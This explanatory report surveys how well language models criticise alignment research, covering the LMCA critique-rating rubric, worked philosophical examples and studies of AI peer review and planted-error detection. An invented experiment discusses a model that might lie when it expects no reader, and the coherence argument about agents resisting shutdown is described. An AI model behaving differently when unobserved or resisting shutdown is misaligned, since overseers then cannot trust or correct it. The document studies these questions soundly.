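# How well language models criticise conceptual and empirical alignment research

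## Experiments, proofs and arguments in alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to check whether a given system does so. Checking is difficult because nobody can measure this directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that it would not be safe to put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as tests of honesty or probes that read a model's internal activity, and then judge how far the results apply to the system they worry about.

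Many alignment researchers now show their drafts to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a critique, meaning a text that argues against a paper, proposal or position. How useful the critique is may depend on the kind of claim it argues against, and alignment research includes several kinds.

### An experiment, a theorem and an argument

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code, and the models became notably misaligned. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists this study as a typical example of empirical alignment work, which uses experiments on models to support claims about AI systems. A sceptic might ask whether secure code has the same effect, or whether the effect appears in other models, and researchers can run experiments to test both.

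A theorem is open to a different sort of check. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence ("reach this state, then that one"), and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

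|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

whenever n is greater than 1. Take a transition that happens half the time and an agent that matches the optimum (δ = 0). If the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1; with 201 it is at most 0.05. The proof works by offering the agent either-or choices between incompatible goals. Its choice reveals which goal is likelier to succeed, and enough of these choices pin down the probabilities. A critic of the theorem checks whether the bound follows from the assumptions, and competent readers will normally end up agreeing.

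The third example is an argument that writers on AI safety had used for some fifteen years when Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, set it out in three lines:

1. There are "coherence theorems", which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is representable as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
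3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Writers usually go on to suggest that such agents would tend to acquire power and resist being shut down. The argument concerns machines that did not exist when people began making it, and no proof alone could show that those machines will meet a theorem's conditions. Work of this kind is called conceptual alignment research. It rests mainly on argument and addresses questions that no accessible ground truth or agreed method settles.

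Papers rarely make only one kind of claim. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem and also report an experiment in which they recovered a world model from a trained agent, with smaller errors as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They also make claims that neither the proof nor the experiment can establish alone. One is that their definition captures what people mean by a general agent. Another is that an agent "contains" a world model if an outsider with the right algorithm can extract one from its behaviour. A reviewer could verify all the algebra and still be unable to give useful criticism of either claim.

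Experiments also depend on conceptual judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. Somebody must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did there, even though the task looks well defined. Part of a conceptual dispute can also become a mathematical question. After Thornley's essay, a follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, made the disputed claim precise and proved it false in general. The labels "empirical" and "conceptual" therefore fit single claims better than whole papers, and a fair test of a model's criticism has to consider which claim the model was criticising.

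### What makes a question conceptual

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual, roughly, if it has two properties:

- There is no realistically accessible ground truth for the answer, and no widely accepted method for resolving the question.
- People can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question in this sense, but whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not. Whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring large numbers may be hard to establish, but it isn't a conceptual question either, because mathematicians agree on what would count as an answer. The requirement that debate should help excludes questions we can no longer answer, such as what a forgotten person ate on a particular day in 1340. Cooper and colleagues also stress that subjects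 mix conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, a proof can show that a set of axioms is inconsistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

Carlsmith draws nearly the same boundary, based on how people evaluate a piece of work rather than what kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. On this account, a conceptual question can also become empirical. Some hypotheses about deceptive AI systems were purely theoretical when researchers first raised them, but became testable once models were capable enough.

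### Agent foundations

Agent foundations, a branch of alignment research that seeks definitions and mathematics for agency, goals and decision-making, is partly formal and partly conceptual. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tries to explain why outsiders find it hard to classify. Altair sketches ordinary science as starting from an observed phenomenon and looking for a theory that explains it and predicts new observations. Ordinary mathematics starts from axioms and derives theorems, which need not correspond to anything in the world. Agent foundations aims to understand agents, which are part of the world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical.

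Altair says it is hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant, because the powerful agents in question do not exist, building them to see what happens would be reckless, and present models do not display the phenomenon. On this view, researchers need to understand the information they already have. Altair's example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without needing experiments to resolve the problems he ran into. But Altair concedes that the field is still working out which mathematical objects to study.

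A reply beneath the essay criticises the account on this point. The commenter argues that we learn from experiments whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real, and that agents are already available to study: humans, and AI models that anyone can query cheaply. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, they see little reason to trust it about future machines. They add that computation may be unusual among intuitive ideas in how neatly it was formalised. Another reader answers that thought experiments and mathematics gave science many of its basic concepts, including information theory and Turing machines. The commenter replies that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them hard.

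Altair makes a fair case that experiments are a poor tool for finding the right definitions. The case is weaker as a reason to do without experiments once someone has proposed a definition, since a definition of agency that fits neither humans nor current models would at least need an explanation. Reviewers of such work must check that the proof is correct and also ask whether the defined object is the thing the researcher set out to understand, which the proof does not establish.

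### Load-bearing steps and generic objections

A load-bearing step is a premise or inference without which the conclusion loses most of its support. Thornley's essay objects to one such step, the claim that coherence theorems exist, and leaves unchallenged the claim that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies. Thornley checks the theorems that people cite. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, establishes that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it does not involve dominated strategies. Another, the Complete Class Theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If no theorem establishes what the argument needs, the argument as stated is unsupported.

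A defender might appeal to "money pumps", sequences of trades that leave an agent with incomplete preferences worse off. Suppose an agent cannot rank a long-lost wedding album against a Fabergé egg, and that adding a dollar to the egg does not change this. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would then keep the album. If the agent's strict preferences are consistent and it can foresee the trades, the rule never makes it act against those preferences. The defender must therefore assume that advanced agents would not follow such a rule, which Thornley doubts. Someone might still defend the conclusion on other grounds, but they would have to replace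 this assumption.

By contrast, the objection "The argument relies on idealised assumptions that may not hold for real AI systems" is true but generic. It names no specific flaw in this text and would apply equally well to many others, including the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Thornley's objection also concerns an idealised assumption, but it identifies the assumption and describes an agent that could sensibly violate it. Cooper and colleagues accordingly tell their raters that a bare complaint about unjustified claims should generally score zero.

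Language models also raise generic objections to empirical work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses that language models raise in reviews into 14 themes and found that weak experimental comparison with baselines (the simpler or older methods that a new one should beat) was particularly common. This criticism may be fair and serious, provided the reviewer names the missing baseline and explains why it could change the result. *GoodPoint* (2026), which studies feedback on machine-learning papers, found that models without special training, especially small ones, often produce comments that are "bland and general".

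Critics often complain that conceptual papers lack data. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) anticipates this complaint and replies that researchers must identify the underlying disagreements before they can tell whether a survey or citation count has captured them. The reply is reasonable, but it would not excuse the lack of data in a conceptual paper that rested on a checkable factual claim.

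### Four abilities that go by the name of criticism

Studies of models as critics measure at least four abilities:

- finding a flaw in a text,
- choosing the sounder of two research designs,
- rating a critique that someone else has written,
- writing a critique.

Skill at one kind of critical task does not imply skill at another. A model that chooses between two designs will be right half the time by guessing, and it may prefer the better design for a bad reason. A model that finds a known error in a flawed paper may also report nonexistent errors in sound ones, and a test made up only of flawed papers will not reveal this. Rating an objection is easier than writing one in one respect, since the rater does not have to think of it. The history of the coherence argument illustrates this with human readers. By Thornley's account, they only had to look up the cited theorems to see the problem,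 yet the error seems to have gone uncorrected for more than a decade. Many of them could presumably have recognised the objection as a strong one if somebody had shown it to them.

A model may also write a good objection without being able to pick it out from its weaker ones. In the *GoodPoint* data, human reviewers made between five and six separate points per review, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made more than twenty. One of those points may identify a fatal flaw in the paper, but the author still has to find that point among the rest.

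Some projects test whether models can judge criticism separately from whether they can write it. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), their collection of expert-rated arguments, to test whether models judge objections as experts do. They can also have one model write a new objection and a second model rate it, but so far only the judging scores count towards their index. Other set-ups combine writing and judging. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that asks Claude Opus 4.5 to critique a plan for an empirical alignment experiment and then score the plan. A score that matches an expert's does not show that the written criticism was sound.

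### The common view

Many people who use models to get feedback on alignment research believe that the feedback is good on machine-learning experiments and poor on conceptual arguments, where models raise generic objections and miss the step the argument depends on. Cooper and colleagues wrote more broadly in August 2026 that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. In a forum discussion that began in March 2026, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher described models as useful for finding known facts, writing code and occasionally completing a technically dense proof, but "almost always useless" for anything novel. When someone later asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol had changed this, the reply was that it was still unclear, though both were better at the things earlier models already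 did fairly well.

This testimony is useful because it comes from people who try the tools daily, but it is about research help in general, and a model that cannot come up with a new theory may still be able to find the flaws in someone else's. Carlsmith's impressions differ. He expects conceptual research to be harder for humans to evaluate, and worries about automating it for that reason, but already in 2025 he found frontier models "decent at philosophy", better than most smart undergraduates, and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. He was unsure whether conceptual work would prove much harder to automate in practice.

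The common view is therefore still a hypothesis. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested it directly by comparing the same model's criticism of matched empirical and conceptual alignment texts. Such a study would need flaws of similar importance and difficulty in both kinds of text, and experts who agree about them, which is much harder to arrange for the conceptual texts. The available evidence comes from separate studies that measure different abilities, with different models and scoring. If a model scored 80% at spotting errors in experimental papers and 60% on a scale of philosophical judgement, those scores alone would not show that it was twenty points worse at criticising conceptual work.

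## How to tell whether an objection matters

Comparing models as critics requires a way to measure the quality of a criticism. Counting objections is inadequate because a reviewer can make twenty true points without undermining the paper's conclusion. Cooper and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for the LMCA dataset, which an author can also use to judge a single objection. Raters read a position, which may be a one-line statement or a long essay, and then a critique of it. They give the critique seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality and strength matter most, and the others are correctness, clarity, dead weight, single issue and overall.

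### Centrality

Centrality is how much it would weaken the position if the claims under attack were false. It ranges from 0, if the position would be unaffected, to 1, if it would collapse. At this stage the rater ignores whether the critic has shown the claims to be false.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the values in between with a small example. Suppose a position holds that X is 50% likely, that Y is also 50% likely and independent of X, and that either of them is enough to make Z true. Z then fails only if X and Y both fail, so the probability of Z is

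1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

Now a critic refutes X. Only Y can still make Z true, so the probability of Z falls to 0.5. The position has lost a third of what it claimed, and the centrality of the attack on X is

(0.75 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 1/3

If Z had needed both X and Y, its probability would have started at 0.25 and dropped to zero, and the same attack would have had centrality 1. To judge an objection, a reader therefore has to work out how the premises combine to support the conclusion. Authors often give several independent reasons for a conclusion, and a critic who refutes one of them may weaken the conclusion only slightly.

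Raters also read the position fairly literally. Suppose someone argues that the ability to remember everything makes AI agents potentially very dangerous, and a critic describes a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. The critic has refuted the claim that such a memory always makes an agent dangerous, but the position was only that it potentially does. The objection therefore gets a very low centrality score, however convincing the example is.

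### Strength, and why only the product counts

Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. A strength of 0.5 means that a reader who had accepted those claims should now be half as confident in them. In the example above, a critique of X with strength 0.5 would lower the probability of X from 50% to 25%. The probability of Z would then be 1 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.625, which is one sixth lower than before. Multiplying centrality by strength gives this damage to the position as a whole (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6).

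When Cooper and colleagues compare one rater with another, or a model with a human, they use this product and ignore the two separate scores, because the split between them is often arbitrary. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which voters may approve of as many candidates as they like, is a bad system because it violates a criterion the critic considers extremely important. The violation is real, but the criterion is unimportant. One rater may say that the critic attacked the central claim (that approval voting is good) and failed, which gives high centrality and low strength. Another may say that the critic established a minor point, which gives low centrality and high strength. Both products are close to zero, so the raters do not really disagree.

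An objection that says only that a position does not justify its claims has little strength. It is central, because it applies to every claim in the text, but it gives no reason to doubt any of them. Naming one unjustified claim in a long essay at least tells the author where to look, but the objection's strength is still low unless the claim is obviously suspect. Critics generally do much better if they argue that the claim is false. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this view", also adds no strength.

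Raters also give no credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning anyone who held the position would obviously know it already. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, the reply that policies can have downsides is priced in. But a critic who named a serious downside might score well.

### The other scores

Four further scores describe the critique as a piece of writing:

- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, with more weight on the statements that matter most to it.
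- Clarity is how precisely a reader can pin down the critic's meaning after some effort. A dense but rigorous proof would generally score 1.
- Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, such as a remark that the author ignores the complexities of the issue, with no word on which ones. Bad arguments do not count as dead weight.
- Single issue is 1 if the critic makes one independent point and 0 if the critic clearly makes several.

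A critique's correctness often differs from its strength. A list of accurate nitpicks can be entirely correct and have no strength. If a critique contains one sound refutation and nine mistaken arguments, most of it is wrong, but it is still as strong as the sound refutation.

To get the overall score, the rater multiplies centrality by strength and then adjusts the result. Insight and good writing might raise a 0.5 to a 0.6. A perfect refutation inside a rambling text full of errors might get only 0.5. An otherwise sound critique that scores 0.5 should pose a significant problem for the position and have no extremely obvious answer.

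### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the derivation succeeds if both premises are true and purely factual. The experts gave between 0 and 0.05 to the tempting critique that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 overall and praised it for recognising the hidden "ought".

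The word "ought" occurs in the first premise, but only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Two people who disagree about whom Bertie should marry can agree that she has this belief, and they could check by asking her. The critic chose a target that matters, because an ethical first premise would ruin the derivation. But the premise is not ethical, so the critique has almost no strength. Models often make this kind of mistake. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, of the model-written critiques that experts scored at 0.1 or below, a model without special training scored 29% at 0.9 or higher.

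A better critique attacks the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Once we know that she has a belief about what Bertie ought to do, we can accept this premise only if we also accept that he ought to do it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the premise, however well informed Aunt Dahlia is about everything else.

Nelson (2007), in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics*, traces one version of this argument to Danny Mond, whom Toomas Karmo credited in a 1988 article, and a similar one to Nelson's own work in 1995. As Maitzen (1998) explains in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, Karmo counts a sentence as ethical if it is true under one ethical standard and false under another while all other facts stay the same. If the conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline is true under one standard and false under another, a valid argument for it must have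 at least one premise that is also false under the second standard. That cannot be the first premise, because Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are the same under both standards, so it must be the second.

The derivation still fails if a defender supposes that Aunt Dahlia is also wrong about some ordinary fact, such as the time of a train. The second premise would then be false under every ethical standard and would no longer count as ethical, but an argument with a false premise does not establish its conclusion.

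Maitzen criticises Karmo's criterion for classifying "Capital punishment is morally wrong, and Montreal is south of New York" as non-ethical, which it does because Montreal is north of New York and the sentence is therefore false whether or not capital punishment is wrong. Maitzen also thinks that a different argument does derive an "ought" from an "is". Whether Hume was right remains open, and *How to Prove Hume's Law*, by Russell, lists more than a dozen writers on each side, with Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe on both. But Karmo classifies a report of what someone says as non-ethical, and Maitzen does not contest this. People can therefore agree that the tempting critique fails while disagreeing about whether Hume was right. LMCA depends on people being able to agree in this way about most critiques, even when they disagree about the wider question.

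### Two objections to an invented experiment

Cooper and colleagues designed the rubric for conceptual arguments, but its questions also work for experimental papers, because these argue from results to a conclusion. The study, the two objections and all the scores below are made up for illustration.

Researchers fine-tune a model on examples of honest answers, then ask it 1,000 questions that tempt it to lie. In half of the prompts they include the sentence "Nobody will read this answer", and in the other half they tell the model that staff will read it. The model lies 2% of the time in each condition. The researchers conclude that this model is honest whether or not it believes anyone is watching.

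One critic writes that the researchers tested only one model and should test more. A second critic found the sentence "Nobody will read this answer" throughout the training data, always followed by an honest reply. The model may have learned to answer honestly when it sees that sentence, without believing it. A model that lies whenever it really expects no reader could therefore have produced the same result.

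| Score | "Test more models" | "The sentence was in the training data" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Both objections are true, clear and brief, but the first fails because the conclusion is about one model and would hold even if every other model gave dishonest answers. The objection would be much more central if the researchers had claimed that their training works on language models in general. Even then, it would be weak until the critic gave a reason to expect a different result in other models, for instance that larger models more often recognise such prompts as tests.

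The second objection invalidates the inference from "the model behaved the same under both prompts" to "the model behaves the same under both beliefs". It does not show that the model is dishonest, but it doesn't have to, because when the position is an argument, raters consider how much of its support the critic has removed. The researchers could fix the study by writing new prompts that do not resemble the training data. Cooper and colleagues tell raters not to mark a critique down because the proposed method or experiment it criticises would be easy to fix. The same policy makes sense for a finished study, since its results come from the old prompts.

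### Who rated the critiques, and how far they agreed

By August 2026, LMCA contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The positions cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics, and some come from competitive debate transcripts or law-school admission tests. People wrote some of the critiques and language models wrote others. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the makers' earlier announcement, a single rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than thirty. At that time, only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory. The dataset is not public, as the research group Epoch AI notes, so outsiders must ask Redwood Research for access if they want to check the ratings.

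Cooper and colleagues report that Emery Cooper alone rated all but 16 of the critiques. The scores are therefore largely one researcher's judgement, and their value depends on whether other careful readers would score the critiques similarly.

Four raters scored all 52 critiques of 19 positions, a fifth scored the first 43, and a sixth scored the first 23. At first, none of them saw the others' scores. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a score only in response to an argument about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

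The makers measured disagreement with a "loss", a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, the product of centrality and strength has 0.2, correctness and clarity have 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue have 0.05 each. Two raters who differed by 0.1 on each of these would have a loss of 0.1. If the reference rater scores a critique's clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, with a weight of 0.5 each, because the other scores mean little if nobody can tell what the critic is arguing.

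Before the discussion, the raters' scores differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater. Afterwards they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. The later figures make the raters look somewhat more reliable than they are, because each person's final scores are part of the average, and people who talk for eight hours may converge whatever their instructions. A harder test compares other raters with Cooper's first ratings on larger sets of critiques. The loss was 0.139 for Caspar Oesterheld (209 critiques), 0.151 for Chi Nguyen (103) and 0.159 for Alex Kastner (127).

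Some of the early disagreement came from haste. Cooper rechecked most of her scores on the 52 critiques before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best language models' ratings while rechecking, but thought this helped little compared with looking again. Raters also disagreed because they had estimated by eye how much of a critique was correct, and they usually settled those differences quickly.

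LMCA scores a model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would score about 85 rather than 100, because human ratings are noisy.

### What the raters still disputed

After the discussion, any two raters' scores differed by at most 0.3 on the vast majority of the critiques they had disagreed about, though three large disagreements remained. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was right.

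Differences in interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of stubborn disagreement in the dataset. The raters continued to find each other's readings implausible. This is especially likely with long texts, because they may have several conclusions, and how central an objection is depends on which conclusion is the main one. The raters even debated what the conclusion was in a blog post by Oesterheld, who was one of the raters. When a position is ambiguous, the rubric gives extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, but raters must still decide which readings are plausible.

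Raters also disagreed about a critique that used an intuition pump, an imagined case meant to draw out the reader's intuitions. The critique challenged the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. It compared a person born without legs with a person whose government had removed theirs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. All four raters gave the critique a centrality of 1. Three rated its correctness at 0.90 or higher and gave it an overall score between 0.70 and 0.78, while Cooper gave it 0.34 for correctness and 0.35 overall. A rater who does not share the intuition has little reason to score the critique highly, and rereading it is unlikely to change that.

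The last example was an objection that the proposer may have already taken into account. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and should relocate households if quotas failed. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Someone who proposes relocating households has presumably noticed that this restricts people's choice, but may not have given that restriction enough weight.

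Small differences between ratings deserve less attention in the middle of the scale than near the ends. When two raters gave strengths between about 0.2 and 0.8 that were less than 0.3 apart, they sometimes could not find a concrete reason for the gap. Differences near the ends, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had one. Agreement between raters is also limited evidence, since raters who share an intuition will agree about a thought experiment that other readers would find unconvincing. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

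## Finding errors in a finished empirical paper

Criticism is easiest to test on empirical papers. A researcher can plant an error in a sound paper and check whether a model's review points it out, so nobody has to rate the objection on a scale. In the simplest set-up, an author uploads a PDF and asks a model for a referee report. More elaborate systems have a model read the paper several times with a different question each time, let it run code or search the literature, and merge the answers into one review.

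### Model reviews at two conferences

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, was the first to use such a system on all its papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Generating all of them took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

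OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages:

- story: what problem the paper addresses, and whether the evidence supports its main story,
- presentation,
- evaluations: baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics,
- correctness: equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables,
- significance: how the work compares with earlier publications.

It could run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

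Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. On a five-point scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews had better average ratings than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their lead was largest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and for raising issues the respondent had not considered (0.61). Human reviews did better on the other three criteria. Respondents thought AI reviews more often overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38 points), made technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

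In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Many also complained of nitpicking. One author, who otherwise praised the review, found that it leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". *GoodPoint* provides a rough measure of this problem. It collected the points that several human reviewers had raised about a paper and that the paper's authors had accepted and promised to act on. When it drew five of GPT-5.2's comments on each paper at random, about 13% matched one of those points. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since human reviewers also miss things, but an author could not assume that a given comment was important.

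The AAAI-26 survey shows that people liked the AI reviews, but not that the reviews were correct. Respondents chose whether to take part, and authors favoured the AI reviews more than committee members did. Authors may also find it easier to like a review that cannot recommend rejection. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

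*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a more limited use of models at ICML 2026, another large conference. For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed to let reviewers use language models to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to a policy that banned any use. The acceptance rate was 27.0% for papers under the ban and 26.5% for the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where reviewers could use models. The committee members who oversaw the reviews also rated these very slightly higher, perhaps partly because of the length.

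The experiment assigned policies at random, but many reviewers did not follow theirs. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in ways it forbade. The results suggest that permission to use a model for reading and polishing makes reviews slightly longer and changes little else. We can't infer from them what would happen if reviewers received a model's criticism and took it seriously.

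### How many planted errors models find

Biswas and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A model then judged whether each review explicitly identified the error. Reviews from a single request found 43% of the errors, and reviews from the full five-stage system found 64%.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *FLAWS*, from papers accepted at ICML 2025. They had a model list each paper's main claims and then alter the text so that one of the claims no longer held. They gave the altered PDFs to five leading models of the time and asked each for up to ten passages that contained errors, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best. It listed the planted error among its ten passages in 39.1% of the 713 papers, among its first three in 19.2%, and first in 9.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed it among their ten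 in about 20% of papers.

These rates are low partly because the researchers discarded any error that a model had written but could also find when asked to look. Only about 7% of GPT-5's errors survived this and the other filters. The scoring was more lenient, since a model got credit for quoting the right passage even if it misunderstood the error. The drop from 39.1% to 9.0% fits the complaint about priorities at AAAI-26, but it may exaggerate the problem because some of the papers may have contained genuine errors that deserved to be ranked higher.

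Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared newer models in more detail in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all recent. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as a mismatch between methods and results, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

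The auditors tested twelve systems. Some received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that three models found with each prompt, and the results for Claude Code, an agent that runs Claude Opus 4.7 and can execute programs.

| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
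|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the best and worst of the three models were 48.6 percentage points apart in astrophysics and 52.8 in machine learning. Two researchers who tried different models with a casual prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can review papers. Detailed instructions closed much of the gap. They also led Claude Code to write and run 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers, where it had written none with the one-sentence prompt. A concise version of the instructions gave most of the benefit of the full 978 lines, bringing GPT-5.5 to 68.9% and 76.1%.

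The auditors also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies. It checks formulas with computer algebra and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims. Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, more than any other system, and 76.7% in machine learning, where GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did about as well. The downloads helped most in astrophysics, probably because the models' training already covered much of the machine-learning literature.

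### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on clean copies of the papers. They counted an objection as a false alarm if their checks, mostly by other models, showed it was clearly wrong. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were false alarms. The exceptions included the three single models given detailed instructions, whose rates on machine-learning papers were 11.5% to 22.7%. The absolute numbers are still manageable, as GPT-5.5 with those instructions raised 69 objections to the 15 clean machine-learning papers, of which 9 were false alarms.

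Across the stronger systems, 67% of objections to mathematics were false on the machine-learning papers and 30% on the astrophysics papers, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. The auditors used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge the mathematical objections, so the 67% and 30% figures depend on how well that module works. A low false-alarm rate is also little evidence that a system's objections are important, since a correct remark about a typo is not a false alarm.

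Models' overall verdicts deserve less trust than their specific objections. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 papers with human reviews and found that the model inflated the ratings of weaker papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference for papers written by AI, where the organisers tuned the instructions for three reviewing models to bring their scores closer to human ones. One of the models called a paper "technically flawless". Even after this tuning, the models' scores correlated with each other at only 0.48 on average.

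### Local errors and broken links

Most errors in the twelve-system audit are local, meaning a reader can confirm them by checking one passage or comparing two. In the invented honesty study described earlier, a lying rate of 2% in the table and 3% in the abstract would be a local error. The fault that ruined that study was that a test sentence also appeared in the training data, so the results did not support the conclusion even though every number was right. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether models notice missing controls, inadequate experiments or doubtful interpretations, because such faults are harder to score.

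In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers notice when one part of a paper no longer supports the next. They treat a paper as a hierarchy in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the paper's findings. They used a model to alter one level of this hierarchy in each copy so that the support failed. For example, it might turn a correlation into a causal claim, or change "outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods" to "outperforms all existing models". This produced 391 faulty copies of 133 papers. For comparison, they made 540 copies with harmless changes to spelling, grammar, layout or sentence structure.

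Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and the copies. If they noticed the faulty reasoning, their reviews of the faulty copies should on average have contained more comments on soundness, fewer positive remarks and lower scores. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless changes on any of these measures. To check that the method could detect a reaction, the researchers edited existing reviews, adding a comment about the planted fault and lowering the score. With these edited reviews, the difference was significant on all three measures.

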